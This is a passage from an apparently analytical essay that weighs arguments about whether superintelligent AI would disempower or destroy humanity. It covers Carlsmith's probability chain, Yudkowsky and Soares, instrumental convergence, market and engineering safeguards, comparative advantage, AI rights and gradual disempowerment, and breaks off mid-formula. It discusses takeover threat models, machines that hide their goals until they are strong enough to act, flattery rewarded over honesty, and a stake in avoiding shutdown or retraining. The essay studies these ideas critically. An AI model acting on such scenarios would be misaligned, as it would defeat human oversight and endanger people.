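Taking power would also require a lot of practical work. Carlsmith lists possible means, including hacking, money, computing power, automated factories, and human helpers whom the machine pays, persuades or threatens. Each has its obstacles. Chip factories cost billions of dollars, large projects are hard to hide, and defenders would have AI systems of their own. A machine that outperforms the best individual human may still lose to a large organisation with good technology. These obstacles would matter more for a machine slightly ahead of people than for a true superintelligence, though the latter might still face other machines of similar ability.

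### Why indifference could be enough

A machine could harm humans without hating them, even if its goal, such as proving theorems, had nothing to do with people. Humans might be using resources it needed or planning to switch it off.

The argument supports a loss of power better than it supports extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people live all over the world in very different conditions and that some could adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to explain why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail. A permanent loss of power could happen more quietly, as people handed over one decision after another until they had no realistic way to take them back.

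Another problem with the argument is that developers do not pick goals at random from all conceivable ones. Most conceivable goals leave out human survival, but developers train machines on human writing and reward behaviour that people like. The argument therefore needs a claim about the goals that this process produces.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on goals nobody chose

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, researchers who have spent many years warning about AI, make such a claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In an online supplement, *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they write that superintelligence will "with high probability" kill everyone if development continues on its current course. They want humanity to stop development now and resume it once we understand far more.

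They argue first that developers cannot make sure training produces the intended drives. A system that pursues objectives persistently will score well on many hard tasks, so training tends to produce systems with drives of some kind. But many different drives could lead to the same good scores, and nobody can determine a model's goals by inspecting its weights, which number in the hundreds of billions or more. Differences between these drives may become visible only when the machine gains options it never had in training.

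In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. Natural selection favoured a taste for sugar and sex because it helped our ancestors leave descendants. Humans later invented artificial sweeteners and contraception, which let people satisfy these drives without serving their evolutionary function. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence's goals are "vanishingly unlikely" to match human values.

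In a parable in the supplement, Soares responds to the hope that a machine's values will be too varied for it to pursue one thing single-mindedly. A text-predicting system becomes superintelligent, burns the biosphere for fuel and fills galaxies with vaguely human-shaped puppets whose movements satisfy drives it picked up in training. Everything the puppets say is different, so the result is complex, but nobody is there to enjoy it. The parable weakens Amodei's reassurance that models inherit a wide range of motives, because variety protects people only if concern for them is among those motives and carries enough weight.

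The case also rests on the claim that humanity gets no second attempt. Engineers normally learn from failures. They can test weak machines, but these may behave well because they have no chance of taking over. The first test under real conditions would come when a machine was strong enough to take over, and if it did, nobody could learn from the failure. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know how a machine would take over. Similarly, people who play against Stockfish, a chess program, cannot predict its moves but can be confident that they will lose.

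Soares and Carlsmith disagree about how sharp this threshold would be. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), Soares gives the example of a machine that designs microscopic weapons. A design that was 90 percent complete would not have 90 percent of the effect, so a small improvement in ability could make an enormous difference. Carlsmith replies that technologies usually improve gradually. The first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and none crossed the Atlantic until many years later. If dangerous abilities grow like that, people may see serious failures while they can still respond.

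Carlsmith also doubts that we can learn much about AI training from evolution, because developers, unlike natural selection, can watch for unwanted drives and redesign the environment to remove them. This seems right, although developers can correct only what they notice. The weakest step in the book's case is the inference that goals nobody chose are almost certainly disastrous. If developers cannot control a machine's goals precisely, they should be uncertain about what those goals will be. To conclude that disaster is nearly certain, the book also needs to show that even long training towards human approval will leave the machine caring too little about humans.

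### Carlsmith's six steps

In a report he wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Carlsmith considered whether an existential catastrophe would happen by 2070. He estimated the probability of each step in the argument, assuming that all the earlier steps had come true.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that plan, understand power and beat the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 65% |
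| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

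Carlsmith's overall estimate is about 5 percent, but he treated the numbers as rough. When he used low and high estimates for every step, the result ranged from about 0.1 to about 40 percent.

He also gave reasons for doubt. He thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might do much to make systems safe, and that pretending to be safe was a fairly specific behaviour for a system to develop. He expected smaller accidents to come before the trillion-dollar failures and give people a chance to react. He thought humanity might recover control even after damage on that scale, which is roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

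In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he gives a "double-digit" probability that AI will destroy humanity's entire future. This figure is not directly comparable with his earlier estimates because it has no 2070 deadline. He writes that working out the most promising safety plan in detail made him more pessimistic. He describes the plan as either getting lucky or having AI systems short of superintelligence solve the problem in time.

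Some of the original doubt is also out of date. Companies are now working hard to build AI agents, and Rendall and colleagues say coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering. If the first two steps were certain and the other four figures stayed the same, the product would be about 10 percent.

### Do long chains make the risk look too small?

Soares thinks Carlsmith's method of multiplying the probabilities of an argument's steps biases the result downward, a problem Yudkowsky named the multiple-stage fallacy. People who want to seem reasonable avoid extreme probabilities, so the more steps an argument has, the smaller the product becomes. If someone assigns 50 percent to each step, three steps give 12.5 percent and six give 1.6 percent.

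People may also forget to revise their estimates for later steps to reflect that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose governments are equally likely to prove competent or hopeless. With competent governments, there is a 10 percent chance of a trillion-dollar failure and, if it happens, a 10 percent chance that it grows into a total loss of control. With hopeless governments, both chances are 90 percent. Each chance averages 50 percent across the two cases, and multiplying the averages gives 25 percent. The correct answer is 41 percent, because a trillion-dollar failure would make it likely that governments are hopeless, which raises the chance of the next step from 50 to 82 percent.

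Soares gave his own figures for a three-step version of Carlsmith's argument. He put 85 percent on capable systems arriving by 2070, 95 percent on safe ones being much harder to build and 95 percent on unsafe ones disempowering humanity, which comes to 77 percent. He also showed that an equally plausible-looking chain could make survival seem unlikely. If humanity needs at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture, and someone gives these 50, 75 and 60 percent, the chance of survival is only 22.5 percent. (Soares offered these last figures as an example and did not endorse them.)

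Carlsmith answers that some events do require several things to happen together. For example, a forecaster should break into parts the tiny chance that someone wins the lottery and is then struck by lightning during a shark attack. He objects that Soares's survival chain exaggerates what survival requires, since humanity might survive with less than twenty years or with a mediocre research community. His own three-step version still gives about 5 percent. A forecaster commenting on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021) adds that people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, and that working through the necessary steps helps to correct this.

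A little evidence suggests that the bias is real. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023), forecasters with strong track records gave median probabilities for the six steps that multiply to about 0.2 percent, but their median for the whole argument was 1 percent. Part of that difference could be statistical, because a product of medians need not equal the median of the products. Even a fivefold correction would not explain the gap between Carlsmith's original 5 percent and Soares's 77 percent, most of which comes from disagreement about the individual steps.

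### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories* (2025), by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, examines how humanity might survive. It starts with the claims that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either claim is false. This could happen in four ways, each of which faces an obstacle.

| How humanity survives | Main obstacle |
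|---|---|
| Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful | Capabilities keep improving, and AI now helps with the research |
| Humanity bans the research | Countries and companies that break the ban could gain a great deal |
| Powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity | Training may produce other goals, and machines may compete with people for resources |
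| People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Oversight has to keep working indefinitely as the systems improve |

Humanity is destroyed only if all four routes fail, so the total risk is the product of their chances of failure, each estimated assuming the earlier routes have failed. If each chance is 10 percent, the total risk is 0.01 percent; at 50 percent it is 6.25 percent, and at 90 percent it is about 66 percent. Moderate disagreements about each route can produce very large differences in the total risk.

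This approach starts from survival, but it multiplies several numbers to get the probability of disaster, so it can go wrong in the same way as Carlsmith's. For instance, a race between countries could both prevent a ban and weaken oversight. Estimating those two failures separately would make the risk look too low.

The first two routes also avoid disaster by avoiding superintelligence, so they would not lead to coexistence. Only good goals and reliable oversight would allow that. If each has the same 50 percent chance of failure, the risk once extremely powerful systems exist is 25 percent, four times the overall figure.

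### Would power be worth the trouble?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that defenders of instrumental convergence often prove a weaker claim than they need. Power would help with many goals, but it does not follow that most agents would pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, for example, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

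Misalignment comes in degrees. A machine that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but almost certainly harmless. To threaten humanity, a machine would have to care far too little about avoiding human disempowerment, or care about something else so much that it outweighed everything people might lose.

Thorstad doubts that training will produce errors that large. Many standard examples involve very simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that learned to collect keys when its task was to open chests. Language models understand such mistakes well. Using a scenario from Russell, Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. The reply is good evidence that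 the model recognised the problem, but much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would do, because one with dangerous goals would have strong reason to give the same answer.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asked what a rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were picked at random. He found that it would tend to favour choices that left less to chance, protected its existing desires and gave it more options later. But he found no general tendency to acquire resources, and he concluded that his findings gave weak support at best to the case for catastrophe. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, reply that Gallow mostly studied single decisions, whereas dangerous behaviour would probably develop over a series of decisions. A preference for keeping options open also looks more like a desire for power when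 the agent has many choices ahead of it.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in certain formal environments, keeping options open is optimal under most reward functions. Thorstad denies that this establishes a drive towards catastrophic power. The proof also has the same limitation as Gallow's work on random desires, because the proportion of possible reward functions that favour power may differ from the proportion of trained machines that seek it.

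The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin also objects that extreme power may be no more useful to a machine than a moderate amount, and that seizing it has drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that the drawbacks would be small for a machine that could easily win, and that the usefulness of extra power would depend on the machine's goal. A machine whose goal was to have fun tonight would soon have enough power, but one whose goal was to create as much pleasure as possible in the universe could always use more. Even if pursuing its goal directly worked better than seeking power, a capable machine could do both.

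The philosopher Adam Bales questions whether advanced AI would consistently maximise anything, since it might instead have many competing habits, each taking over in particular situations. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that this is possible but argue that training will tend to produce systems that can plan, because planning is extremely useful. Even the habits could include seeking power if that had worked during training. They describe the argument for takeover as credible given current research but say that establishing it would require extensive empirical evidence.

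Both sides appeal to human behaviour. Thorstad thinks most people find world domination unappealing, while Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, citing Carlsmith, think many would take control if they could do it securely. This is hard to settle from history, because almost nobody has had a safe opportunity to take control. If many different superintelligences existed, one that wanted power could be dangerous even if most did not, unless the others stopped it.

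### Does intelligence bring a drive to dominate?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that people wrongly assume intelligence brings a wish to dominate. Evolving in competition gave humans and other animals a survival instinct that can lead them to dominate others. AI did not evolve that way and has no reason to share the instinct.

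The usual reply is that the argument never assumed such an instinct. Russell points out that a robot told to fetch coffee cannot do so if someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to stay on even without any fear of death. This answers the objection as stated, but LeCun and Zador's point still matters. A machine that wants power only as a means will seek it only when the expected gain outweighs whatever else it cares about. A strong enough aversion to harming or overruling people could then stop it, without developers also having to remove an ancient instinct.

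### Would a superintelligence need people?

A more hopeful argument compares humans' position with that of bees. Ten thousand years ago, an intelligent bee might have worried that humans would one day be able to exterminate its species. Humans did gain that power, but they have a reason to look after bees because they need them to pollinate crops. Other species survive because harming them would be more trouble than it was worth. People generally avoid jellyfish rather than try to exterminate them, and they pay almost no attention to plankton. On this view, greater ability makes it easier to cooperate with weaker creatures or avoid them, as well as to destroy them, so it need not make destruction more likely.

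These examples show that a species can survive alongside a much more powerful one, but they are less reassuring about superintelligence. Bees are safe partly because humans have no cheap replacement for all the pollination they do, whereas a superintelligence might be able to replace human work with something better. Whether people and machines could still gain from trade is partly a question for economists. Human indifference has also been disastrous for many rainforest species whose habitats people wanted for other purposes. The number of species that humans leave alone is weak evidence about what would happen to a species that used large amounts of land and energy and could switch its rival off.

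Even the favourable cases fall short of a benign outcome. A superintelligence that looked after humans as beekeepers look after bees would give them no say in their care, and they would be living in something close to Price and Vold's moral zoo.

### Which premise carries the most weight

Carlsmith and Soares both estimate the risk in three steps, and they differ most on the third. Soares's probability is 1.3 times Carlsmith's that capable systems will arrive by 2070, 2.7 times that safe ones will be much harder to build, and nearly 5 times that unsafe ones will disempower humanity. For the first machines that outperform people at important tasks, then, the premise that matters most is that they would succeed in disempowering humanity, because humans might notice the danger, resist and recover.

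A superintelligence that was better than humans at almost everything, including strategy and persuasion, would probably win a conflict with them unless other powerful machines helped to stop it. The argument that it would displace humans therefore depends mostly on the claim that its goals would give too little weight to human survival and control. Orthogonality shows that such goals are possible, and instrumental convergence explains why they would be dangerous, but neither establishes how likely training is to produce them.

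A machine with somewhat mistaken goals could still be safe if it had a firm aversion to taking control from people. The danger depends on how reliably training creates that aversion, and whether it lasts once the machine is able to take control. Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty that humans would be displaced is justified only if training almost always fails to produce a lasting aversion. Many companies may build such machines, and a single failure could be enough to displace humans, so anyone confident of safety must expect training to succeed almost every time.

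## Arguments that profit, correction and trade would keep machines safe

AI companies want products they can sell, engineers repair the faults that users report, and models learn mostly from human writing. Optimists argue that these facts make a machine with dangerous goals much less likely than the philosophical argument implies. Some economists and lawyers add that even a machine with the wrong goals might gain more by trading with people than by robbing them.

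### Unsafe machines as bad products

A company that buys a machine to run its warehouses wants it to follow instructions. If the machine ignores them, the company loses money and stops paying for it, so developers who cannot control their machines should lose business to those who can. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect market forces to be the main reason people stay in control, because poorly controlled AI "will be too error prone to make business sense". They also think that alignment training was important in making language models fit to sell.

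Organisations also hand over responsibility in stages. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a machine that took every order too literally would therefore never get an important job. They imagine telling a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, people would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave a similar machine control of a factory.

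Self-driving cars fit the argument fairly well. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and had the best safety record. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and closed. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for lax safety. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety partly explains why some of these companies did better than others. But a handful of companies is a small sample, and part of the pressure came from regulators who could revoke a licence. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* warns that without enough regulation and clear standards, such companies will cut corners to reach the market quickly.

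Narayanan and Kapoor accept that markets often fail to make products safe. American garment makers, meatpackers and steamboat operators competed by neglecting safety, because other people suffered much of the harm, until regulation stopped them. Social media is a more recent example. Researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do, so social media companies have less to fear than carmakers. After a car crash, investigators can usually find out whether the car was at fault, and the maker's reputation suffers at once.

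Almost the whole cost of a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company that caused it. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that would cost the world $1,000 trillion. Its shareholders can lose only what the company is worth, so the risk costs them $10 billion on average, but it costs the world $10 trillion. A company that cared only about profit would therefore spend at most $10 billion to remove the risk, and might not spend even that if a rival was about to launch a similar product. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a careless company's eventual bankruptcy is little consolation if the company has destroyed civilisation. Their solution is to prevent any one company from becoming that powerful.

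Buyers can also reward only the behaviour they see. A machine that hid its goals and obeyed until it was strong enough to stop would pass the paperclip test and every later one, and would earn its maker an excellent reputation. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an important but ordinary engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals, use other AI systems to detect lies, and add safeguards outside the model. These methods help, but customers cannot use most of them, so developers would need a reason besides sales to look for faults that no customer had noticed.

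The AI Futures Project, a group that expects very rapid progress, disputes that buyers are so careful. Its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), argues that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption. When the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and produced violent abuse for hours, its owner took it down briefly, and millions of people soon went back to asking it questions. The group also expects the most important users to be governments, armed forces and the AI companies themselves. A model that a company uses only for its own research has no customers to disappoint. This is probably the largest gap in the profit argument, because the first superintelligence may well begin as an internal research tool.

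### Safety by trial and error

In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview given while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, LeCun compares superintelligence with the first transatlantic jet. He says it would have been stupid to build one in 1960, put a thousand people in it and send it across the ocean untested. Engineers made airliners extremely safe over several decades, using methods that few passengers could follow. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him comparing worries about superhuman AI today to worries about turbojet safety in 1920. He expects engineers to design machines that can produce only outputs that satisfy certain built-in objectives, and he thinks choosing these guardrails would be somewhat like writing laws.

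Aviation shows that people can make a dangerous technology safe without solving every problem in advance, though TIME's editors added a note that this trial and error killed thousands of passengers. After each crash, engineers could examine the wreckage and change the design. Yudkowsky and Soares think people would not get that chance with a superintelligence. Built-in guardrails are objectives too, so designers could leave something out of them. Legislators can amend a law after someone finds a loophole, but only while they still have the power to amend it.

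*Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation between LeCun and Manyika (2026), discusses why LeCun thinks superintelligence still needs a few conceptual breakthroughs. Engineers will have more chances to learn from weaker systems if these breakthroughs take decades than if AI systems help to find them quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a more detailed plan, which accepts that AI capabilities may increase indefinitely but aims to prevent capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. They would borrow methods from other kinds of engineering, such as regular audits, circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and strict limits on what each system can access. They would also put many defences outside the model. A model writing a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, but an email filter can catch the fraud whether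 a person or a model wrote it. Stronger defences of this kind would also make it harder for a misaligned machine to do damage.

The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is close to human level, and thinks they could give people time to find something better. It doubts that they would hold against a superintelligence, just as a good password stops ordinary criminals but not Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. For the same reason, the CIA does not rely on computer security alone and also checks that its staff aren't working for the enemy.

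Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence depends on their prediction that AI will not become meaningfully more capable than people who have AI to help them. In 2025 they predicted that it would not clearly beat trained humans at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit in either field should be at the human level. Much of this dispute is therefore about whether superintelligence is possible. Anyone who asks whether people could live safely with superintelligence, assuming that it is possible, rejects one of the main reasons for Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism.

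Another argument is that careful organisations will adopt AI slowly, which would leave time for corrections. But Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) point out in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. The same would be true of a machine working against people.

People also disagree about whether to wait for more evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could settle the matter. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. Astronomers had seven years to take those measurements. Waiting makes sense when the evidence will arrive before the disaster, but the first conclusive evidence about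 a superintelligence's goals could be an attempt to take over.

### The doomed rock climber

Gradual correction works best when the first failures are small. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that safety measures could delay the first failure until it is much larger. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so giving it to her may turn a few broken bones into a death.

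The argument about AI has four premises:

1. A serious failure will happen at some point. (One definition they offer is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures increase the power that AI is likely to have when it first fails.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

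It follows that people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and ask readers to decide which premise to reject.

Suppose the damage a first failure would cause doubles every year. A safety measure that delays the failure by three years then makes it eight times as bad. If the measure might instead prevent failure, it lowers the expected damage only if the chance of prevention is more than seven in eight. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety measures can become reliable enough, because every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or equipment, and near-perfect safety requires far more precision than causing damage does. AI could strengthen defences, but if it strengthened attacks equally, random fluctuations would sometimes give attackers the advantage, with more at stake each time.

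But the doubling can't go on for ever. Once a failure would kill everyone, delaying it further gives people extra years of life and makes the outcome little or no worse. Cappelen and colleagues accept this if damage has a maximum, though they mention that a machine might do worse than kill people, such as torture them for ever. The argument is therefore most convincing when applied to measures that turn a failure people could survive into one they could not.

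People could also use the extra time to learn. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the same reasoning applies to every new climb, and that human institutions learn too slowly to keep up. They accept that fixing handles to the rock could be a great idea, because handles make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab if she slips. Strict limits on what a machine can access are more like handles than chalk. A reader in a LessWrong discussion of *AI Safety* objects that many safety advocates want to pause AI development, which would stop the climb.

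The example still shows how the profit motive could interfere with gradual correction. Companies have the strongest reason to remove the failures that customers notice. If they do this without changing the goal behind the failures, people will lose their early warnings, and the machines will gain more power and responsibility before anyone discovers the problem.

### Learning values from human writing

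Developers have much more control over a model than parents have over a child. In *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope note that developers can read and change every weight in a model and can repeat a test as often as they like. Nobody can do either with a human brain, yet most children grow up with reasonably good values. Belrose and Pope also argue that human values must be fairly simple, because nearly everyone learns them in childhood, while advanced science takes years of specialised study. Human writing is full of these values, so a model should learn them before it knows enough to be dangerous. They put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1 percent.

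If Belrose and Pope are right, human values have a compact structure, contrary to an assumption of Marklund and colleagues' theorem. Machines would also be less likely to have completely inhuman goals, which counts against Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty of disaster.

But understanding a norm does not guarantee acting on it. A good swindler, for example, understands honesty. Children may be a poor comparison because they are born with a capacity for sympathy and attachment that helps them care about the rules they learn. Developers have to produce something similar through training, and they cannot yet tell from a model's weights whether they have succeeded.

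Errors in the training scores make it harder to train a model to be honest. Suppose human raters prefer the honest answer in 95 of 100 comparisons and a flattering one in the other five. A model that always answers honestly wins 95 times, while a model that predicts which answer the rater will prefer wins all 100. Both models have learned what honesty is, but training rewards the second one more. A defender of Belrose and Pope could answer that honesty is simpler to learn, since a model with a hidden aim must also keep track of when to act on it. Only experiments can show which behavior training produces and whether it lasts in unfamiliar situations.

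Even a model that sincerely adopted human norms would adopt some bad ones. Price and Vold describe humans as deeply tribal and quick to ignore the suffering of strangers. They warn that if people taught an AI that some suffering doesn't matter, those people could not trust it even if it was on their side. A machine that learned to care mainly about its own group might not count humans as members.

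### Comparative advantage

Economists have a reason for hope that does not require the machine to care about anyone. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as their relative strengths differ. For example, a superintelligent machine might be better than a human worker at both designing computer chips and mining zinc, but both could still gain from trade if the machine's advantage were larger in one task than in the other.

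| | Chip designs per hour | Kilograms of zinc per hour | Designs given up for each kilogram of zinc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose that in an hour a person can design one chip or mine 1 kilogram of zinc, while a machine can design 100 chips or mine 10 kilograms. If the machine needs 10 kilograms of zinc, it can spend an hour mining and give up 100 designs, or it can buy the zinc from people for 40 designs. The people spend ten hours mining, in which they could have made only 10 designs themselves. The trade leaves the machine 60 designs better off and the people 30 better off.

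This doesn't guarantee that people can live on what they earn. The machine can do an hour of a person's mining in six minutes, so it will never pay more for that hour than six minutes of its own time are worth. If an hour of machine time costs $100, a person can earn at most $10 an hour, and if that price falls to $1, at most 10 cents. The comparative advantage doesn't change, because the figures in the table are the same in both cases.

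Cheap machines would make many products cheaper, so even a tiny wage might buy a lot of some things. But people need food and housing, which take land and energy. If machines can use the same land and energy to produce something more valuable, they may bid up the price beyond what people can pay. Horses could still pull carts after lorries arrived, but in most places their work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them.

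The example also assumes that the machine respects property. Suppose the land and energy that support the miners during those ten hours could instead run the machine for one extra hour. If the machine took that land and energy, it could use the hour to mine the zinc itself and give nothing in return. It would save 100 designs, compared with 60 from trade. Trade makes both sides better off than if they left each other alone, but a much stronger party may gain more by taking the other's resources.

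### When theft might not pay

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) asks when a machine with that third option would hold back. His imagined machine does not value human welfare and wants zinc, which people own, to make paperclips. He considers several situations, most of which put people at the mercy of a much stronger machine.

| Situation | What the machine does | What happens to people |
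|---|---|---|
| People can punish theft for less than the theft would cost them | Trades | They receive the market price |
| People cannot punish it but can move to a rival machine's territory | Takes part of their output, if it is patient | They keep enough to make staying worthwhile |
| One machine rules and nobody can leave | Taxes them, if it is patient | They keep enough to go on producing |
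| The machine has only one chance to take anything | Pays in advance, if it is patient enough | They receive payment, or produce only what they need |

The third case is closest to what pessimists fear. Thompson applies an idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure ruler has an "encompassing interest" in the prosperity of the people he taxes. Let S be what the machine gets in the first year if it takes everything, and s what it gets in each later year, when people have little reason to work. Let T be what it gets every year from a moderate tax, and δ the weight it gives to next year's income relative to this year's. It prefers to tax if

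δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The left side is next year's lost income, discounted, and the right side is the immediate gain from taking everything. If, for example, S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the machine taxes people if it values next year's zinc at least two-thirds as much as this year's. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. Some researchers have suggested designing machines to care only about the short term as a safety measure, but Thompson therefore warns that this could make them more destructive.

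In the fourth case, people protect themselves by producing only enough for their own needs. The machine can't steal zinc that nobody has mined, so if it wants more it has to pay in advance. Thompson adapts this from a study of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. People do better here than under the patient ruler, but only because the model assumes that they can refuse to work and that the machine can't force them.

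Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires that people can neither punish the machine nor escape it, and that the machine is impatient. But a patient machine could also cause it. Thompson's formulas rely on the machine getting less zinc each year after seizing everything than it would from taxes, which is true if it depends on human miners. If it could run the mines with its own robots and get 60 a year, it would gain by seizing them however patient it was. Greater patience would strengthen its incentive, because it would give more weight to the future years of higher output.

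Thompson argues that the machine's time may be too valuable to spend on mining, so it would leave the work to people. That argument holds only while the machine's capacity is scarce, and a superintelligence could presumably build more computers and robots. Thompson also considers a machine that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that people might pay it to do less harm, but it is unclear what they could offer such a machine.

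Survival under a patient ruler would also fall well short of a benign outcome. Thompson says the same logic applies to enslavement. A far-sighted owner might give people healthcare and education, but only to the extent that this increased what it could take from them.

### Legal rights for machines

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose changing the incentives through law. AI systems are currently property. They cannot own anything or enforce a contract, and their owners can switch them off or retrain them at will. Salib and Goldstein argue that a capable machine with its own goals would gain little by cooperating under these conditions, and people who expected it to resist would have reason to strike first. Each side might then attack even though both would be better off at peace.

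One proposal is to give superintelligent machines the right to make contracts, hold property and sue people who wrong them. Humans and machines could then make many small deals, and each side would risk losing the profits from all future deals if it attacked the other. Companies already have similar rights without being human, and the argument doesn't depend on whether machines are conscious.

The proposal seems most useful for machines powerful enough to cause trouble but still dependent on human customers, suppliers and courts. In Thompson's terms, people can still punish theft by such machines. A superintelligence that no court could restrain would keep its promises only while doing so suited it. In the meantime, rights would make a machine harder to correct or switch off, because it would have a legal claim to its own money and computers. It could become very rich without breaking any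 law, and then outbid people for the land and energy they need.

### Success that people might regret

Price and Vold think that successfully training machines to be kinder and fairer than the people who built them would lead to a "destination problem". Morally superior machines would presumably discourage some things people now do, such as favouring their own group over outsiders. Price and Vold accept that losing a freedom can be progress, as when societies gave up slavery and child labour in factories. But people argued over those changes and made them for themselves. An AI that allocated hospital resources more fairly than senior doctors would leave the doctors with less discretion. If this happened throughout society, people might live under better decisions than their own but have little part in making them.

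LeCun expects people to stay in charge. In his conversation with Manyika, he compares scientists who use AI to professors who supervise PhD students. Even if the machines are better at research, he says, "we will still be their boss", because people build these tools for their own benefit. But LeCun also says that managers who want breakthroughs should hire the best researchers, point them in a good direction and get out of the way. If machines were better than people at nearly everything, a boss who managed them this way might soon do little except approve their suggestions.

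*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that ordinary competition could have this effect across whole societies, even if no machine rebelled. Companies need people as workers and customers, and governments need them as taxpayers and soldiers, so both have a reason to look after them. That reason weakens as machines take over these roles. Companies that still wait for human decisions lose business to faster rivals, and governments that get most of their revenue from AI have less need to listen to their citizens. Machine-run businesses could also use their wealth to influence politics, which would make the change harder to reverse. Thompson's patient ruler looks after its subjects for much the same reason, and would stop once it no longer needed their work.

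Narayanan and Kapoor see part of this danger. They write that when a person has to approve every decision an AI system makes, usually either the person starts approving decisions without properly checking them or the system loses out to a less safe competitor. They expect the risk of accidents to discourage companies from giving up too much control. That risk would restrain companies while machines make damaging mistakes, but less so as the machines became more reliable. According to the forum post *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer*, Narayanan has described a foreseeable future in which chief executives could leave most of their big decisions to AI.

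Kulveit and colleagues do not show that this outcome is inevitable. People could own shares in the machines' output, and voters could require human control over important decisions, much as they have demanded safer factories and food. People would have the most bargaining power while companies and governments still depended on their work.

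## Economic models that weigh the gains against the risk of extinction

People who still have bargaining power must decide what to use it for. Both banning superintelligence and rushing to build it could lead to large losses. Governments face a similar choice on a smaller scale when they decide how much to spend on safer roads, and economists have methods to help them. A few researchers have applied these methods to AI, asking how high the chance of extinction would have to be before people should turn down the gains from AI.

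### When to switch the machine off

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate g while it runs, but has a probability δ each year of killing everyone. People decide in advance to run it for T years. If they survive, they switch it off and keep their new standard of living for ever. For simplicity, Jones assumes that there is no growth without AI, and that all the growth and danger arrive at once.

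If consumption per person starts at c₀, running the AI for T years raises it to c = c₀ × e^(gT), and the probability of survival is e^(−δT). Let u(c) be the utility, or well-being, that a person gets from a year of consuming c. Death has a utility of zero. People should choose the T that makes expected utility as high as possible:

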